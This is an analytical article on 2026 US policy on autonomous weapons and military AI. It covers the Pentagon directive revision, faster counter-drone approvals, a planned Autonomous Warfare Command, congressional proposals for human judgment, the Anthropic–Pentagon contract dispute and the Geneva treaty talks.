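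Small wording changes in the revised directive could have large effects. Just Security points out that some weapons the armed forces field as semi-autonomous are technically able to act autonomously, and that only policy keeps them in the semi-autonomous category. A new sentence in the directive could let such a weapon act autonomously without the months of engineering that change would otherwise take. The wording on lost radio links, exemptions, waivers and "specific target groups" therefore matters more than any general promise about human judgment.

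### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth signed the counter-drone memorandum on 28 September. It requires officials to sign an explanation for every refusal and shortens several reviews, according to ExecutiveGov. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. A military service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

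Some of these changes remove waste without reducing safety. Two services learn little from both running the same test, and a base that waits a year for a jammer is undefended until it arrives. The ten-day limit also starts only when the lawyer has the required information, so a careful lawyer can insist on seeing error rates first.

The interim approvals are riskier. Officials will let units use a system before the longer-term paperwork is complete if testing points to "low or manageable risk". ExecutiveGov's account gives no figure for either level of risk. If an official accepted 300 clean trials as a sign of low risk, soldiers could receive a gun that still picks the wrong target once in every hundred attempts. Officials must also reuse one unit's test results for other commanders who face the same threat, even though two bases can face the same drone in very different surroundings.

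Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November. Vincent reports that the corrections mostly concern which lawyers handle the paperwork, but that officials must now also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote. Under this rule, an official who refuses an unsafe weapon must record the refusal as a risk, even if it prevents an accident.

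The Pentagon says the September memorandum does not change the rules on using counter-drone weapons in operations. If so, the department has loosened approval without changing the crew's authority to fire. That is still a substantial change for supervised base defences, which mostly skip the senior review.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral. He argued that the Pentagon's procedures could not keep up with changes in warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is meant to build and supply drones and robots for the whole military.

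The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page schedule for setting it up, dated 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission covers cheap uncrewed systems, rapid production and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapon. The mission statement does not mention human judgment or safety.

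Sources disagree about how much the Pentagon needs from Congress to create a new combatant command. Vincent writes that the command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* cites a law that already lets the president create one and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The article is more specific than Vincent's account and partly compatible with it, because it adds that special powers over budgets and buying may need legislation and that the Senate would have to confirm the commander. According to the November schedule, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if there is no new legislation.

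For human control, the command's powers over testing matter more than its rank. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. The people responsible for delivering autonomous weapons quickly would then run some of the tests that might delay them. They would know the weapons well but would have a reason to pass borderline results. This risk would be smaller if the Pentagon's independent testing director kept the final say over test plans and results.

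### Fewer people to apply the rules

A rule can also weaken in practice while its text stays the same. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Of the ten officials who answered the auditors' questions, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

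The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun working to follow the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way the directive is. But the staffing figures do not depend on the sample. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten approved posts by February, and the auditors expected it to fill no more.

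The independent testing office faces a similar problem. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an article for the Arms Control Association. The directive would still require realistic tests against an adapting enemy, but fewer people would be available to check that the tests were realistic.

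### What Congress may add

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive, waivers, and each year's approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports help Congress scrutinize the Pentagon's decisions but don't give it control over them, because no law requires the Pentagon to wait for Congress to respond before it acts.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process, so the Pentagon could no longer drop either by issuing a new directive. It would also say what the standard requires. According to Liang, weapons would have to:

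- allow operators to supervise them, and give operators enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that permits manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses may be the most valuable to record, since they happen more often than wrongful attacks and give officers a reason to reconsider before anyone dies.

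In the same draft, the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The committee also asks the Pentagon to assess whether relying on AI erodes essential fighting skills. The Patriot crews' lost practice in tracking aircraft would support that concern.

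The list's strictness depends on the meaning of "allow". If a weapon must allow supervision throughout an attack, the law would exclude a drone that keeps searching for targets after it loses its radio link, but the drone would pass if it only needed to have a supervision mode. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That is accurate, but the ban has the same weakness as the directive, because someone still has to decide what is appropriate.

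Several accounts credit the provision to Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot. Liang traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from one that Kelly sponsored. Trump's memorandum orders a revision without dictating most of its content, and the law would set a minimum that the revision could not go below. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in suggesting that the measure would effectively override the memorandum. The best case for a law comes from Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi whom the journal consulted, who points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. Tsotniashvili also warns that a law without ways of holding people to account could preserve the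 appearance of control while actual control erodes.

The House Armed Services Committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves most of the answers to the department. It goes further than the directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision that would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. That would cover decision-support software such as Maven.

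U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's stricter bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and give that commander "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". It would again count any unintended damage as an unintended engagement, restore the lost-link rule that the Pentagon dropped in 2023, and extend that rule to autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft.

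The wording of Schiff's bill also has problems. It calls a weapon autonomous if it can identify, select *or* engage targets without further human involvement, while the directive says "select *and* engage". With "or", a fire-and-forget missile that a pilot aims at a radar might count as autonomous, even though the bill has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons. The lost-link rule forbids attacks on individual targets, groups or types of target that an operator has not previously selected. A lawyer could argue that an operator who selected "tanks of this model" before launch had met this condition, so the drone could keep hunting such tanks without a link.

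None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Senate committee voted 18–9 on 10 June to send its bill to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that senators were still trying to begin debate on it on 27 July. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that leaders of the House and Senate committees were negotiating a final version between themselves after Thanksgiving. They could keep the Senate's list, adopt the House's deference to the Pentagon or drop the subject. Support for the new command in that bill also looked tenuous, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

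### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can forbid certain military uses of their models by contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a contract that barred its use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions, and the company refused. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

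Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better models could solve the reliability problem, perhaps quite soon, and tests could show when they had. The second argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. It is also stricter than American policy, which has never required a person to make the final decision every time.

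The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Its democratic argument is reasonable, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. Officers also need to know before a battle whether their tools will work. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a West Point centre on the law of war, reports that the department already had a policy on human judgment and that its later agreement with OpenAI, a rival company, referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

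But "any lawful use" does not rule out autonomous weapons. American policy allows them once officials approve them, and no one has identified a general rule of international law that bans them. A contract that refers to existing policy protects people only as long as that policy stays the same, and within months of the dispute Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the policy. The Pentagon has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the country fights, but Anthropic had grounds to doubt that a reference to policy would keep limits in place. This is an argument for putting the limits in a law that no single supplier or defence secretary can alter.

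The contract terms would also have covered only part of the problem, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not stop staff from using a model to find and rank targets for people to approve. Officers reportedly used Claude in the campaign against Iran. The strike on the school in Minab did not involve an autonomous weapon, so the checks on that target list would have been just as weak even if Anthropic had won every point about such weapons.

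In his June memorandum, Trump sided with the Pentagon in the dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade, materially modify or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits. They can make exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days.

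The stated purpose is to protect troops. A remote off switch controlled by a supplier would be a serious weakness, because an enemy might hack it or the company might use it during a battle to gain leverage in a contract dispute. Removing the switch takes no control away from operators or commanders, but it removes a check from outside the chain of command and so loosens the limits that suppliers can impose.

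It is less clear how the rule applies to a fault. Suppose a company discovers that an update makes its model confuse ambulances with trucks. The company could warn the Pentagon but could not withdraw the update by itself, so how soon the fault was corrected would depend on how quickly an official answered. It is also unclear whether a model trained to refuse certain requests "prevents use" under the memorandum. If it does, the government could demand a version without those refusals, and the safeguard inside the model would be lost, like one in the contract.

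### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute.

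The United States rejected the phrase "human control" at that session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Its delegates have argued for years that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, that no single fixed standard can suit every weapon, and that such a standard would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it. In the institute's example, a counter-drone gun under heavy attack may need less human input than a drone circling over a city.

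The example is persuasive, but it supports different rules for different settings rather than no minimum at all. Good faith is also a state of mind, so it doesn't guarantee that a person can control a weapon. An operator who presses the abort button in good faith can't stop a drone whose radio link is dead. The institute reaches a similar conclusion from the 20-second reviews in Gaza. It thinks the American standard may become a formality without minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

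The institute overstates what Directive 3000.09 requires when it writes that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene and override a weapon. The directive requires this of supervised weapons, but it also allows unsupervised ones.

China has long favoured a narrow definition of the weapons a treaty should cover. In a 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and learns, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. A ban that applied only to weapons with all five features would affect very little. The Harpy would stay legal because it attacks only radars and does not learn, and so would any drone with a working abort command. China could therefore support such a ban while building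 most of the autonomous weapons its armed forces might want.

The September 2026 definition gave the negotiators a common subject. In November, the treaty's members held the review conference that the experts had been preparing recommendations for. They agreed to spend two years working on an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Supporters of a treaty secured further talks, while the United States and others that oppose new legal duties accepted no binding commitments. For now, the conference has not changed anyone's control over a weapon, and armies will keep buying drones during the talks.

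Trump and President Xi Jinping of China also discussed AI that month, in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

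If Bessent's account is right, the two governments have accepted a principle that the American delegation in Geneva would not write into a text as "human control". The word "involved" may explain the difference, because it covers both a commander who launches a Harpy and an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds. Both governments could keep the promise without changing any weapons unless they write down which decisions a person must make and with what information.
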